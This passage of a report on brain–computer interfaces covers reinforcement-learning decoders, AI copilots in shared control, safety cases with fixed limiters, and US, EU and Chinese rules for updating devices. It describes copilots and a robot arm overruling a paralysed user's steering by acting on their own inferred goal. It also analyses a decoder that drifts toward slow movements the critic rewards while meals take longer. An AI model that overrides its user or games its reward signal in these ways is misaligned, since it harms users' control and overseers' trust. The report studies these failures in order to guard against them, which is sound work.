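Reinforcement learning could also help after large, sudden changes in the signals. If half the electrodes fail and the cursor wanders, its path may no longer reveal any target. The marmosets' decoder recovered from such a loss within about five trials, but it had perfect feedback. A critic that uses the same implant as the decoder may fail along with it, so a puff of breath or a glance at a button would then be a safer source of reward. The man in Card and colleagues' study regained cursor control each day with less than a minute of ordinary calibration, so a user who can follow instructions for that long has little reason to sit through a decoder's trial and error.

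Reward could also express goals that only the user knows. Two routes to the same cup may differ in speed, noise or how close the arm passes to the user's face, but the cursor methods would count both as successes. For someone who can still use an eye tracker, as this man could, asking the user is likely to work better than a critic that scores 68% at best. Reading the evaluation from the brain makes more sense for people who have lost every dependable way to answer, but they are also the hardest to train a critic for, because they cannot easily confirm that its labels are right.

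## An AI copilot trained on its designers' reward

A user with a weak decoder may still control a device well if software does part of the steering. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the user's decoded command and an automatic assistant together determine what the device does. Engineers often call the user the pilot and the assistant the copilot. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Sangjoon Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two copilots with people who controlled a device through scalp electrodes. One copilot, trained by reinforcement learning, helped steer a cursor, and the other used a camera to help a robot arm pick up and place blocks.

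The assistant here was trained by reinforcement learning, while the decoder learned from labelled examples. Such an assistant gets information about what the user wants only through the decoded command, so the user's influence depends heavily on how much weight that command gets.

### Combining two commands

A common method is to take a weighted average. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write it as

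a_output = α a_robot + (1 − α) a_user

At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the assistant does. Suppose the user pushes right and the assistant pushes up equally hard. The device then moves 18° away from the user's direction at α = 0.25, 45° away at 0.5 and 72° away at 0.75. Collier and colleagues call this the disagreement angle. Many systems raise α as their confidence in the user's predicted goal increases, so wrong guesses made with high confidence are the hardest for the user to overrule.

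In an experiment by Collier and colleagues, 24 people steered a seven-joint robot arm towards objects with a joystick. With more assistance, they performed better but had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. The researchers also describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of an arm with full automation. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

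### A decoder that had to ignore the eyes

Lee and colleagues' decoder used a neural network to interpret the scalp signals and a type of Kalman filter to help turn the network's output into movement, according to the abstract in the study's public data record, *Data* (2025).

To calibrate the decoder, the researchers first showed each participant the name of an action, such as "Left Leg", and asked them to perform or attempt it repeatedly for 20 seconds. In the next task, which gave live feedback, the name appeared at one of eight positions on the screen, and the cursor moved towards it whenever the decoder recognised the action. The position was unrelated to the action, so "Left Leg" could appear at the upper right. Voltages from eye movements towards the target therefore did not help identify the action, and the decoder had to learn to ignore them. The researchers then tried to predict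 the target's position from the network's internal activity and did no better than chance, which is good evidence that the decoder was not simply following the participants' gaze.

Four people completed the experiments, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. Such an injury normally leaves the arms unaffected, so he was not a typical candidate for a brain-controlled arm.

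The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but their brain signals for the attempted leg movements were not distinct enough. The researchers did not try a different mental task, with which these two might have succeeded. Another volunteer with a spinal cord injury learned to control the cursor in two dimensions but left for personal reasons. The results therefore come from people whose signals already suited the decoder, and they don't show whether a copilot could help people whose signals did not.

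### Faster cursor control

In the cursor test, a target appeared at one of eight positions on a circle, about 8 centimetres from the centre. The participant had 24 seconds to reach it and had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high as without it. For the other participants it was 2.1 times as high, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The earlier abstract in the data record gives 4.3 for the paralysed man.

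A person with a smaller ratio can gain more targets per minute. In a made-up case, one person goes from 1 target a minute to 3.9, while another goes from 4 to 8.4. The second person's ratio is lower (2.1 versus 3.9), but their gain is larger (4.4 targets a minute versus 2.9).

The copilot learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO works in rounds:

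1. The copilot acts for a batch of steps, here 2,048.
2. A value network, which is a critic in the textbook sense, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation.
3. The algorithm compares what happened with that estimate, and makes actions that did better than expected more likely.
4. It limits how far each round can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, an action that had a probability of 0.30 gains nothing more from the update once its probability reaches 0.36.

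Lee and colleagues trained the copilot for 1.2 million steps, or nearly 600 such rounds. Its networks had a memory, so they could use recent events as well as the current situation. Sangjoon Lee told Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the system infers the user's intent from its surroundings, how the task works, earlier commands and the decoder's current output.

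### Who defines good assistance

Nobody can rate 1.2 million steps one by one, so a copilot trained in this way needs a reward that software can calculate. Its designers have to choose the formula. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a common approach, which balances success in the task against departures from the user's command. In a simple form,

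r = r_task − λ‖a_output − a_user‖²

The number λ sets the copilot's penalty for changing the user's command. Suppose the copilot can gain an extra 0.5 in reward by steering to a listed target, but has to change the command by one unit to do so. Overruling the user then gains it 0.3 overall if λ = 0.2, but loses it 0.3 if λ = 0.8, in which case it should leave the command alone. The user may never know that somebody chose this number. No single value suits everyone, because a user with a poor decoder may want to be overruled often, while a user with a good one may find that infuriating.

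The copilot also needs a user to assist during training. At ten steps a second, 1.2 million steps would take 33 hours of a person's time, so simulated users are an attractive alternative. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* calls the choice of simulated pilot a central design challenge.

*Brain-controlled operator model-driven deep reinforcement learning for adaptive brain-machine collaborative control* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person who commands a mobile robot through scalp signals, and includes this simulated operator's commands in the robot's training. The method found targets better than the alternatives tested, especially when the brain signals were decoded poorly. Users most need help in that situation, but the robot also has to act mostly on its own.

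A simulated user is useful only if it behaves like a real one. *A reinforcement learning based software simulator for motor brain-computer interfaces* points out that a live user's reactions to an imperfect decoder are hard to model. Its simulator replaces the person with a second learning program. A copilot makes the modelling harder because the user also reacts to what it does. A user who feels the copilot pulling the cursor to the left may push harder to the right, or relax and let it finish the movement. If the simulated user does neither, these reactions first occur when a real person uses the copilot.

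The simulated user's goals also affect what the copilot learns. If the simulated user always aims for one of eight targets, the copilot can earn its full reward by treating every command as an attempt to reach one of them. It never has to learn what to do when someone wants to leave the cursor between targets.

### An arm that grips by itself

The robot-arm copilot used a fixed rule for picking and placing. A camera filmed a table with four blocks and four crosses, and an image-recognition program located them from the descriptions "small cube" and "cross". The participant steered the arm above the table. When it came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of the centre of an available block or cross, the arm automatically picked up or put down the block.

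In the paired task, participants moved one block to one target. They did this both with the copilot and without it:

| Participant | Trials in each condition | Successes alone | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with spinal cord injury | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Able-bodied participant H1 | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Able-bodied participant H2 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Able-bodied participant H4 | 32 | 12 | 30 |

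Everyone did better with help, but the paralysed man still failed in more than two thirds of his assisted trials. His successes probably weren't luck, because an arm moving at random to one of the four blocks and then to one of the four crosses would get both right once in 16 attempts, or about twice in 32. This baseline is rough, since some blocks may have been easier to reach from the starting position.

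In the sequential task, participants moved all four blocks to the four crosses in a given order. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, report 93% success with the copilot, compared with 10 out of 32 in the paired trials. The rate was higher mainly because participants could pick up a misplaced block and move it to the correct cross. A paired trial ended as soon as the participant put a block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement.

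The percentages probably also measure different things. The paralysed man's 93% would fit 26 of 28 blocks placed correctly, but not a share of fully correct sequences, because he completed only seven (six correct would be 86%, and seven would be 100%). Lee and colleagues list only assisted trials for the sequential task, so the paired task is the better guide to how much the copilot added.

### When the arm overruled its user

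In four of the paralysed man's seven sequences, the rule was stricter. The arm had to be within an inch of a block or cross, and the software had to rank that object as his most likely goal. The ranking used the distance to each object and the direction of the decoded movement.

Twice, he steered the arm to a cross and it did not put the block down. Lee and colleagues report delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Another time, the arm picked up the wrong block. The researchers left these trials in their results unchanged, although the failures made the system look worse.

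The decoder had worked in these cases, because the arm had reached the right place, but the software then inferred a different goal and acted on it. As printed, the software's scoring formula multiplies the distance to an object by the angle between the decoded movement and the direction of the object, and the software selects the object with the highest score. The score is almost zero for an object the arm has already reached, so a more distant object could score higher. If the software used the formula as printed, this could explain the missed placements.

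The simpler rule, which used only distance, avoided this conflict, but the arm would pick up any available block it came close to, even if the participant was only passing over it on the way to another. The blocks stood 12 to 14 centimetres apart, which left room to steer between them. Steering would be harder on a kitchen table with a mug, a glass and a bottle close together. With either rule, the participant had no separate command for gripping or releasing, so the software had to infer that decision from where the arm was.

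### The case for assistance

The researchers mainly argue that an interface's benefits should clearly outweigh its costs and risks. A copilot can raise performance without surgery. In UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), study leader Jonathan Kao says the team is looking for less risky and less invasive ways to restore some independence to people with paralysis or ALS. Sangjoon Lee hopes users will be able to do everyday tasks for which they now depend on caregivers.

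UCLA Samueli also says that the risks and costs of surgery outweigh implants' current benefits. This is hard to reconcile with the experience of the man in Card and colleagues' study, who has used his implant at home for thousands of hours. The argument for scalp electrodes is stronger for people who can't have surgery or don't want it.

For those people, full control of every movement may be an unreasonable standard. Someone who wants a drink usually cares about getting the glass, not about controlling each joint of the arm. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes direct control through a BMI as slow and mentally demanding, especially for movements in several dimensions. But the review also warns that poorly calibrated assistance can frustrate users and that the lack of standard tests makes systems hard to compare.

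In a comment on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández of Miguel Hernández University says he thinks the copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. He also points out that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The paralysed man's results make it plausible that the user keeps control over which block to choose, but Fernández's view does not fit the trials in which the arm moved regardless of where the man had steered it.

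### Separating help from substitution

A higher success rate cannot show how much of the success came from the user. A copilot that knew the right target could reach it every time while ignoring the brain altogether. Researchers could use four tests to distinguish an assistant that carries out the user's choice from one that makes the choice itself:

| Test | Result if the user chooses | Result if the copilot chooses |
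|---|---|---|
| Replace the brain signals with signals from other trials | Success falls to chance | Success hardly changes |
| Ask the user to stop where there is no listed target | The device stops there | The device goes to a listed target nearby |
| Change the instruction halfway through a movement | The device turns soon after the user's command does | The device continues to the first target |
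| Make the copilot favour the wrong target | The user can still reach the right one | The device goes to the wrong one |

Removing the brain signal tests whether the copilot depends on it. Pohlmeyer and colleagues shuffled their marmoset recordings for a similar reason. The test is especially important when only one target is visible, because a copilot that can detect the target could succeed without any input from the user, much as the critic in the avatar study could use the instruction it received. A fair test needs several visible targets, with the instruction given only to the user.

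The number of targets also affects how much the user has to contribute. Choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes three bits of information, and the copilot can supply the rest of the movement. In the sequential task, there are 576 possible orders in which to move four blocks to four crosses, so specifying one takes about 9.2 bits. The paralysed man needed about six and a half minutes, a rate of 0.024 bits a second, which is about a hundredth of the rate in the cursor-typing study that Girdler and colleagues cite. This is a lower limit on the information in his brain signals, since he also steered the arm between the objects. But it shows how little information a user may need to provide when the assistant knows all the options.

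At home, a user may want to put a mug down on an empty part of the table. An arm that releases objects only over recognised targets can't do this, however clearly the user steers. Lee and colleagues point out that the image-recognition program could be extended to other objects, but this would still not cover every empty space. Wang and colleagues say that unknown targets need further research.

**Changes of mind.** Suppose a copilot starts with two equally likely targets, a mug and a telephone, and each reading of the user's command doubles the odds in favour of the one it points to. After six readings towards the mug, the odds are 64 to 1. If the user then decides on the telephone, six readings towards it only make the two equally likely again. A copilot that also increases its assistance with confidence will pull hardest towards the mug just when the user changes their mind. The copilot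 could give older readings less weight, but it would then react more to the decoder's random errors. Users could correct a finished mistake in the sequential task, but this is easier than redirecting a moving arm.

Researchers could bias the copilot towards a wrong target and measure how strong the bias must be before the user can no longer overcome it. This would be more informative than testing a copilot that usually guesses right, because the user's ability to overrule the copilot matters most when it is wrong.

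Asking users whether they felt in control is worthwhile, but it answers a different question. In the theory that Collier and colleagues use, people feel a loss of agency when the outcome differs from what they expected. Users might therefore still feel in control of a copilot that ignored every command, provided it always guessed correctly. The disagreement angle is similarly limited because it measures how far the device departed from the decoded command, which may differ from what the user wanted.

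### Intervening only when every goal would benefit

Members of the same UCLA laboratory had already designed a more restrained copilot. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, allow it to replace the user's action only if its own action would be better for every possible goal. They first train an expert program that can see the goal, and use its Q values to compare the two actions. For N possible goals g, the copilot's advantage is

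A = (1/N) Σ sign[Q(s, a_copilot | g) − Q(s, a_user | g)]

The sign is +1 when the copilot's action is better for a goal and −1 when it is worse. The copilot takes over only when A = 1, which means its action is better for every goal. If there are four goals and the copilot's action is better for three and worse for the fourth, A is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the user's action stands.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method with people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A crash is bad wherever the player wants to land, so the copilot can prevent one without knowing the destination. Participants controlled the spacecraft better with the copilot than alone. They also felt more autonomous than with a copilot that was always active, and preferred the new method to both alternatives.

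This approach handles uncertainty about the goal well, but it would probably help less in the eight-target cursor task. Almost every direction from the centre leads towards some target, so the copilot would seldom find an action that was better for all eight. The method also protects only the goals that its designers included, so if the user wants something else, the copilot may replace a sensible action because it looks bad for every goal on the list.

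### Rewarding the decoder for the copilot's work

A copilot can also cause a decoder that learns from reward to reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose the decoder is right in 60 of 100 movements, and the copilot corrects half of the other 40. The device reaches the target 80 times, but in 20 of those cases the decoder was wrong. If the decoder receives a reward for each success, a quarter of its rewards strengthen a mistake. A critic based on error-related potentials would have the same problem, because a user who sees the device go to the right place has no error to react to.

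The designer could instead judge the decoder's command before the copilot changes it. This requires knowing what the user wanted, which the copilot may help establish. If it helps the user reach more targets and the user confirms them, the software can label the earlier commands, much as Wilson and colleagues did with inferred targets. But the labels will be wrong if the user confirms a target they didn't want. A tired user may accept the telephone because getting the arm back to the mug is too much trouble, and the decoder would then learn that the user had wanted the telephone.

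## What must be shown before a learning decoder is used at home

On 13 March 2026, China approved the brain implant NEO for sale to people with paralysis, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one in July. Its electrodes sit on the protective layer around the brain and pick up activity when the user thinks about moving a hand. A robotic glove then moves the hand. According to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), hospitals had tested NEO on 32 patients before the approval. Two American companies have implants in trials.

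Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved the start of its LINK trial. LINK is a pivotal trial, which is meant to supply the main evidence for a later application to sell a device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's earlier work. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the company did not give the trial's size or length.

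Paradromics is at an earlier stage, with a feasibility study at three American hospitals. Paradromics (2026) reports that the study's first participant received a long-term implant in June 2026 and now uses it for synthesised speech, text messages and phone calls.

Little is public about how these companies update their decoders. China Daily's report and Paradromics' announcement do not discuss it. Neuralink wrote in 2024 that, after some electrode threads had pulled out of its first participant's brain, it changed its recording algorithm and how it turned signals into cursor movements. Engineers made those changes, so they are not evidence that the decoder learns from reward.

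In August 2026, the FDA let Paradromics' participants connect their own laptops, tablets and phones to their implants without separate permission for each device (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). The company must follow an agreed deployment and testing process (HospiMedica, 2026, *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices*). The FDA thus approved a procedure instead of each device. A learning decoder would need a similar agreement, but the risks are different because a decoder's mistakes can move a machine.

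### A feeding arm and its safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In an imaginary example, a robot arm feeds a man who cannot move his own arms. An implant records from his motor cortex, and ten times a second the decoder chooses which way to move the spoon. A critic detects his brain's response to mistakes and sends the decoder +1 or −1. He eats three meals a day of 40 spoonfuls each, so the spoon approaches his face 120 times daily.

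The spoon could hit an eye or a tooth, spill hot soup, or arrive while the man is still swallowing. In its 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse such hazards from the user's point of view, including hazards that arise when an algorithm changes. It also asks them to make sure that the failure of any single component does not cause an unacceptable risk. For example, if the picture from the camera that tracks the man's face freezes and he turns his head, the arm will move to where his mouth was. The arm therefore has to stop whenever the picture is more than a fraction of a second old, even if this sometimes interrupts a meal unnecessarily.

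### Random movements near the face

Suppose the decoder tries a random direction in 5% of its choices in order to learn, and the spoon spends three seconds close to the face on each approach. The decoder makes 30 choices in that time, so about 79% of spoonfuls would include at least one random movement near the face. A meal would include about 60 such movements.

The obvious safeguard is to let the decoder learn only in practice sessions, with an empty spoon and the arm well away from him. During meals it would use fixed weights and make no random choices. The practice sessions would take him time and effort, and a caregiver may have to set them up. The decoder would also learn under conditions that differ from a meal, where chewing, hunger and conversation may change the recorded activity. Any drift between sessions would go uncorrected.

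Even without random choices, the decoder will sometimes misread him. The arm therefore needs a limiter, a separate program with fixed rules that checks every command before it reaches the motors. The decoder must not be able to change those rules. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to detect a problem and stop, a spoon travelling at 25 centimetres a second can move another 7.5 centimetres. Slowing the spoon to 5 centimetres a second reduces this to at most 1.5 centimetres, but the last 15 centimetres then take 3 seconds instead of 0.6, which adds about a minute and a half to each meal.

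The limiter can also keep the spoon away from certain places, such as the eyes, but it must leave a narrow corridor open so that the arm can reach the mouth. The limiter will therefore block some movements the user wants to make, such as taking food from the side or scratching his cheek with the handle of the spoon.

A limiter, like an AI copilot, can spoil the decoder's training. If the limiter turns a movement towards the user's eye into a harmless one, the critic may reward a dangerous command. The software could skip learning whenever the limiter has changed a command, but the decoder would then learn nothing from its most dangerous mistakes. The designer could instead add a fixed penalty for every blocked command, which would require knowing only the position of the user's face, not the user's goal.

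### False penalties that come in runs

False penalties do the most damage when several come close together. If each correct movement independently has a 10% chance of a false penalty, the chance that five in a row are all penalised is 1 in 100,000. But if the user has toothache or is annoyed by something on television, the rate might rise to 60% for a while, and the chance would then be about 8%.

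Developers can limit how much the decoder's weights change in one session, so that a bad fifteen minutes cannot undo months of learning. But when the signals really do change, a decoder with this limit might need many sessions to recover, whereas the marmosets' decoders needed only a few trials.

The software could also stop learning after a run of penalties. But such a run may mean that either the critic or the decoder has failed, and no one could tell which from the penalties alone. Someone would have to run a short test with known targets to find out, which might delay the man's lunch.

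### Slow drift towards what the critic likes

A gradual change is harder to notice. Suppose the critic penalises movements that evoke a surprise response in the user's brain. A slow, hesitant arm rarely surprises the user, so the decoder could earn more reward by moving the arm slowly towards the mouth and stopping short of it. The decoder would then receive fewer penalties each day, even as meals took longer.

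Developers therefore need to test each update with measures that do not depend on the critic, such as how many spoonfuls reach the mouth, how long they take, how much food falls off and how the man himself rates the meal. The software should block each new version until it passes these tests.

Each new version of the decoder should be tested against a fixed standard as well as against the version it replaces. If each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, 30 updates could lower the success rate from 95% to 65% without failing a single test. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which deals with planned changes to AI-based devices, gives a good example of a fixed standard. A manufacturer that retrains a hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms has to show that the monitor's ability to detect real emergencies remains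 within a set margin of the original, unmodified device's.

Suppose developers want such a test to detect a fall in success from 95% to 90% four times out of five, and to reject a version that still succeeds 95% of the time no more than once in 20 tests. They need roughly 150 to 200 movements, which take about half an hour at ten seconds each. They also need known targets, or the man's confirmation of each result.

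Frequent updates increase the risk because a faulty learner has more chances to pass the test. If it produces a new version with 90% success on each of five nights, and each version has a one-in-five chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. Updating less often, with a longer test each time, would be safer but would track drift less closely.

An automatic check can first run a candidate version of the decoder on stored recordings, which would reveal gross faults such as always moving left. But the man cannot react to the new version in a replay, so it still needs a live test with an empty spoon before he eats with it.

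### Returning to an older version

If an update passes its tests but performs badly at home, the arm should be able to return to a version that worked. In its change-plan guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer has such a roll-back plan. For this arm, the software would have to restore both the decoder's weights and the settings that scale the brain signals, and remove suspect feedback from any store of past trials. If that feedback remained, the restored decoder would train on it and go wrong again.

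An old version may also no longer suit the man's brain activity, and he may since have adjusted that activity to the newer decoder. The old version's age is a poor guide to whether it will still work, because the fixed decoder in Wilson and colleagues' live test did better on day 28 than on day 14. Developers would have to test the old version regularly, which would require yet more practice, and provide a final option that does not use the decoder. For example, the arm could withdraw slowly along a fixed path, and the caregiver could finish the meal.

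To find out which part of the system failed, investigators need a log of the brain features, the critic's output, the decoder's command, any changes the limiter made and the software version in use. With 512 features recorded 50 times a second, as in Card and colleagues' home system, and four bytes per number, using the decoder at meals for an hour and a half a day would produce about 200 gigabytes of feature data a year, which is manageable. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the log would hold a year of the user's brain activity, recorded at home.

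### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each movement has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of n movements without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, developers need about 3,000 movements without harm to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. This man would make that many at meals in 25 days. If one movement causes harm, developers need about 4,700 in total to show the same bound.

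One in 1,000 movements is also a weak standard for serious injuries. At 120 movements a day, it would allow a serious injury about every eight days. To show that the arm seriously injures the user less than once a year, developers would need three years of use without a serious injury.

All this assumes a single fixed version of the decoder. If the decoder updates every night, each version makes only 120 movements, and a day without harm puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on that version's rate of harm. A version that harmed him on average once in 100 movements would still have a 30% chance of causing no harm that day. After 25 days without harm, there are 3,000 harmless movements, but they come from 25 different versions. They limit the average rate of harm across those versions, and the next version's rate may be above that limit.

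The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a tired user, a badly placed camera or a failing electrode can affect every spoonful in a meal. As a result, 40 spoonfuls may provide little more information than a few.

Developers could instead test the learning procedure itself. They would follow many users through many updates and count how many ever received a harmful version. The same formula applies, but n is now the number of users. If a trial of 32 people, the number who tested NEO, found no case of a particular injury, the injury could still affect about 9% of users. The share of users harmed is the right quantity to estimate, since a manufacturer would sell the procedure, but estimating it requires a far larger trial than any in this field so far. Even then, the result would hold only for users whose signals and critics resembled those in the trial.

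### Testing the part that does not learn

The most practical way around this problem is to make the arm's physical safety depend as little as possible on the decoder, by using a separate limiter on the arm's movements. The limiter stays the same from day to day, so evidence about it accumulates. Engineers can also test it without a person, by sending it the worst commands they can think of while the arm moves near a dummy head.

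At ten seconds per command, 3,000 tests take a little over eight hours. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests, or 35 days with one arm and three and a half days with ten. If the spoon cannot hit the dummy hard enough to injure a person, whatever the decoder commands, then a bad update mostly makes the arm less useful, and the half-hour tests of success rates may be enough.

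One weakness of this argument is that the engineers choose the test commands and the dummy's movements, so the calculated bound applies only to situations like those they thought of. Another is that a real person coughs, has spasms and leans forward unexpectedly.

The limiter also protects him only from harms it can detect. A spoon that moves slowly along the permitted corridor can still bring scalding soup, or a second mouthful before he has swallowed the first. Sensors could measure the food's temperature, but only he knows whether he is ready for the next mouthful. For hazards the limiter can't detect, safety still depends on the decoder decoding his signals correctly and on his having a separate way to stop the arm.

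Home trials would then have to test the whole system, including the people who help the user. The FDA recommends studying implanted BCIs in homes because laboratories may not reflect the risks and benefits of actual use. It also wants trials to assess the caregiver's safety and whether they have the time, attention and physical ability to help. If the safety case relies on a caregiver to supervise practice and notice when the spoon creeps, the trial should measure how often the caregiver does both in the sixth month.

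### What American rules would allow

FDA's 2021 BCI guidance, listed in its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*, is not binding and presents the agency's initial thinking. It recommends at least a year of follow-up, partly because implanted electrodes can lose their signals over time. It covers only implants, so it would not apply to an arm controlled through scalp electrodes.

Its suggested entry criteria include being able to speak or type on a computer and not depending on a ventilator. Researchers may justify different criteria, but a trial that adopted these would exclude people who can answer only through brain signals, for whom a reward read from the brain makes most sense.

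For updates after a device reaches the market, the central instrument is the predetermined change control plan. A US law of 2022 allows the FDA to approve planned changes together with the device, so that the manufacturer need not apply again for each one. In the 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes, with the performance each should achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing updates
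- an assessment of the benefits and risks

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the earlier version in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. It also sets out when a change still requires a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

The 2024 text explicitly includes automatic software changes, which it also calls "continuous learning", and changes that differ from patient to patient. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. It wants a limited number of specific, testable changes. A plan for the feeding arm might therefore allow only the decoder's weights to change, by no more than a stated amount, after a practice session, and only if the new version passes a fixed test. A decoder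 that updated itself during every meal would be much harder to fit into such a plan.

If the arm installed a version that had failed its test, this would depart from the plan, and the manufacturer would probably need a new authorisation. The manufacturer would probably also need one for a new purpose. For example, it could not use a plan for feeding to let the arm learn to shave its user.

The guidance is less clear about the evidence needed for a decoder built for one person. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites. That suits software that analyses X-rays in many hospitals, but this man's decoder works only with his brain. Sessions on separate days could provide partly independent data. To get data from several sites, a manufacturer would have to test the learning procedure in other users, and their results would be little evidence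 of how well his latest weights work. The FDA encourages makers of implants and other high-risk devices to discuss their plans with it early, and this question would probably be settled in those discussions.

A change plan takes effect only with permission to sell the device, which neither Neuralink nor Paradromics has yet. The AI guidance also does not cover changes to parts without AI, such as a limiter with fixed rules. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a general guidance on change plans for all medical devices as one to finalise, but FDA had not issued the final version by the end of 2025, according to its *FY 2026 Real Time Report*.

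### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places powered implants and their accessories in its highest risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess devices, must examine the design and approve any later changes that could affect safety or performance. A strict reading could require approval for every overnight update to the decoder. Under a more workable reading, the notified body assesses the update procedure and its limits as part of the original design, and updates within those limits do not count as changes to the approved device. The 2017 text does not specify how much updating can be approved in advance this way.

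The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that a system learns after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. High-risk systems must also record events automatically. If they keep learning, their providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is clear in a decoder that learns from the user's brain responses to the movements it produces.

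Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. A manufacturer planning a launch in Europe needs to check the consolidated text for the date in force.

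The table applies the American and European rules to four ways of updating the arm. The entries are interpretations, because none of the texts discusses a decoder trained by its user's brain.

| How the decoder changes | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fit it to each user with a fixed method | Acceptable if the authorised device includes the method | Acceptable if the assessed design includes the method |
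| Engineers retrain it and review each version | Possible under a change plan | Approval needed if safety or performance could change |
| It updates itself after practice, within limits and after a test | Possible under a change plan, case by case | AI Act allows for it; device law leaves room for dispute |
| It learns without limits during meals | Hard to describe as a specific, testable change | Hard to describe in advance |

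In China, the State Council's medical-device regulations, revised in 2021, require approval for high-risk devices and a further registration for substantial changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. The device regulator's 2022 guideline on AI products applies this to algorithms, so a major update needs a change registration. A registered decoder can still be fitted to each new patient, and reviewed updates are possible if the manufacturer registers the major ones. An arm that adopted a new decoder every night would comply only if the regulator treated the learning procedure, with its limits and tests, as the registered design. NEO's approval does not show whether the regulator would do this, because the public account of the approval does not specify whether NEO's decoder changes after surgery. A Chinese industry standard for BCI devices took effect in January 2026, but it covers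 terminology.

Regulators in all three places weigh a device's risks against its benefits, but none of these texts sets an acceptable rate of harmful movements for a decoder that keeps changing. The manufacturer must propose a rate and say what it applies to. If a regulator required every version to stay below one harmful movement in 1,000, the manufacturer could never show this from ordinary meals for a decoder that updated nightly. With enough users, the manufacturer could show that the learning procedure met a bound, if the regulator accepted that instead, but any one user might still be eating with an unusually bad version.

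## How the user can correct, stop or refuse the device

If a decoder goes wrong during a meal, its user needs a way to stop the arm at once, even if a regulator has approved the device. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) shows how safeguards outside the decoder can protect people from a much heavier machine. A man with tetraplegia in California used a brain implant to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan. His decoder learned from labelled examples, and Zou and colleagues describe no part of the system that learned from reward.

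### Driving a car from another state

The man was 50 and had two arrays of 96 electrodes, one in the hand area of the motor cortex and the other in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that helps to plan movements. He imagined moving his right thumb, and the decoder turned his brain activity into the positions of two markers on a screen. Moving the blue marker to the left or right edge turned the steering wheel further that way. Moving the red marker to the top sped the car up, and moving it to the bottom slowed the car down.

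At the start of each session, the participant calibrated the decoder by imagining his thumb following a cursor to known targets. If the decoder kept pulling the cursor to one side, he told the researchers, who adjusted a setting. A user who cannot speak would need another way to report this.

| Task | Runs | Average delay | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, mock town without traffic | 4 | 1.33 s | 0.78 |
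| Real car, obstacle course | 36 | 0.75 s | 0.94 |
| Simulated car, town with traffic | 10 | 0.20 s | 0.92 |

The delay is the time between the marker's movement and the car's visible response in the video. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by 0.8 for each collision and by 0.9 for each lane deviation, missed stop sign or red light. In the mock town, the participant could ignore lights and stop signs. In the simulation, 20 able-bodied people using a joystick averaged 0.82 after only 15 minutes of practice, much less than he had.

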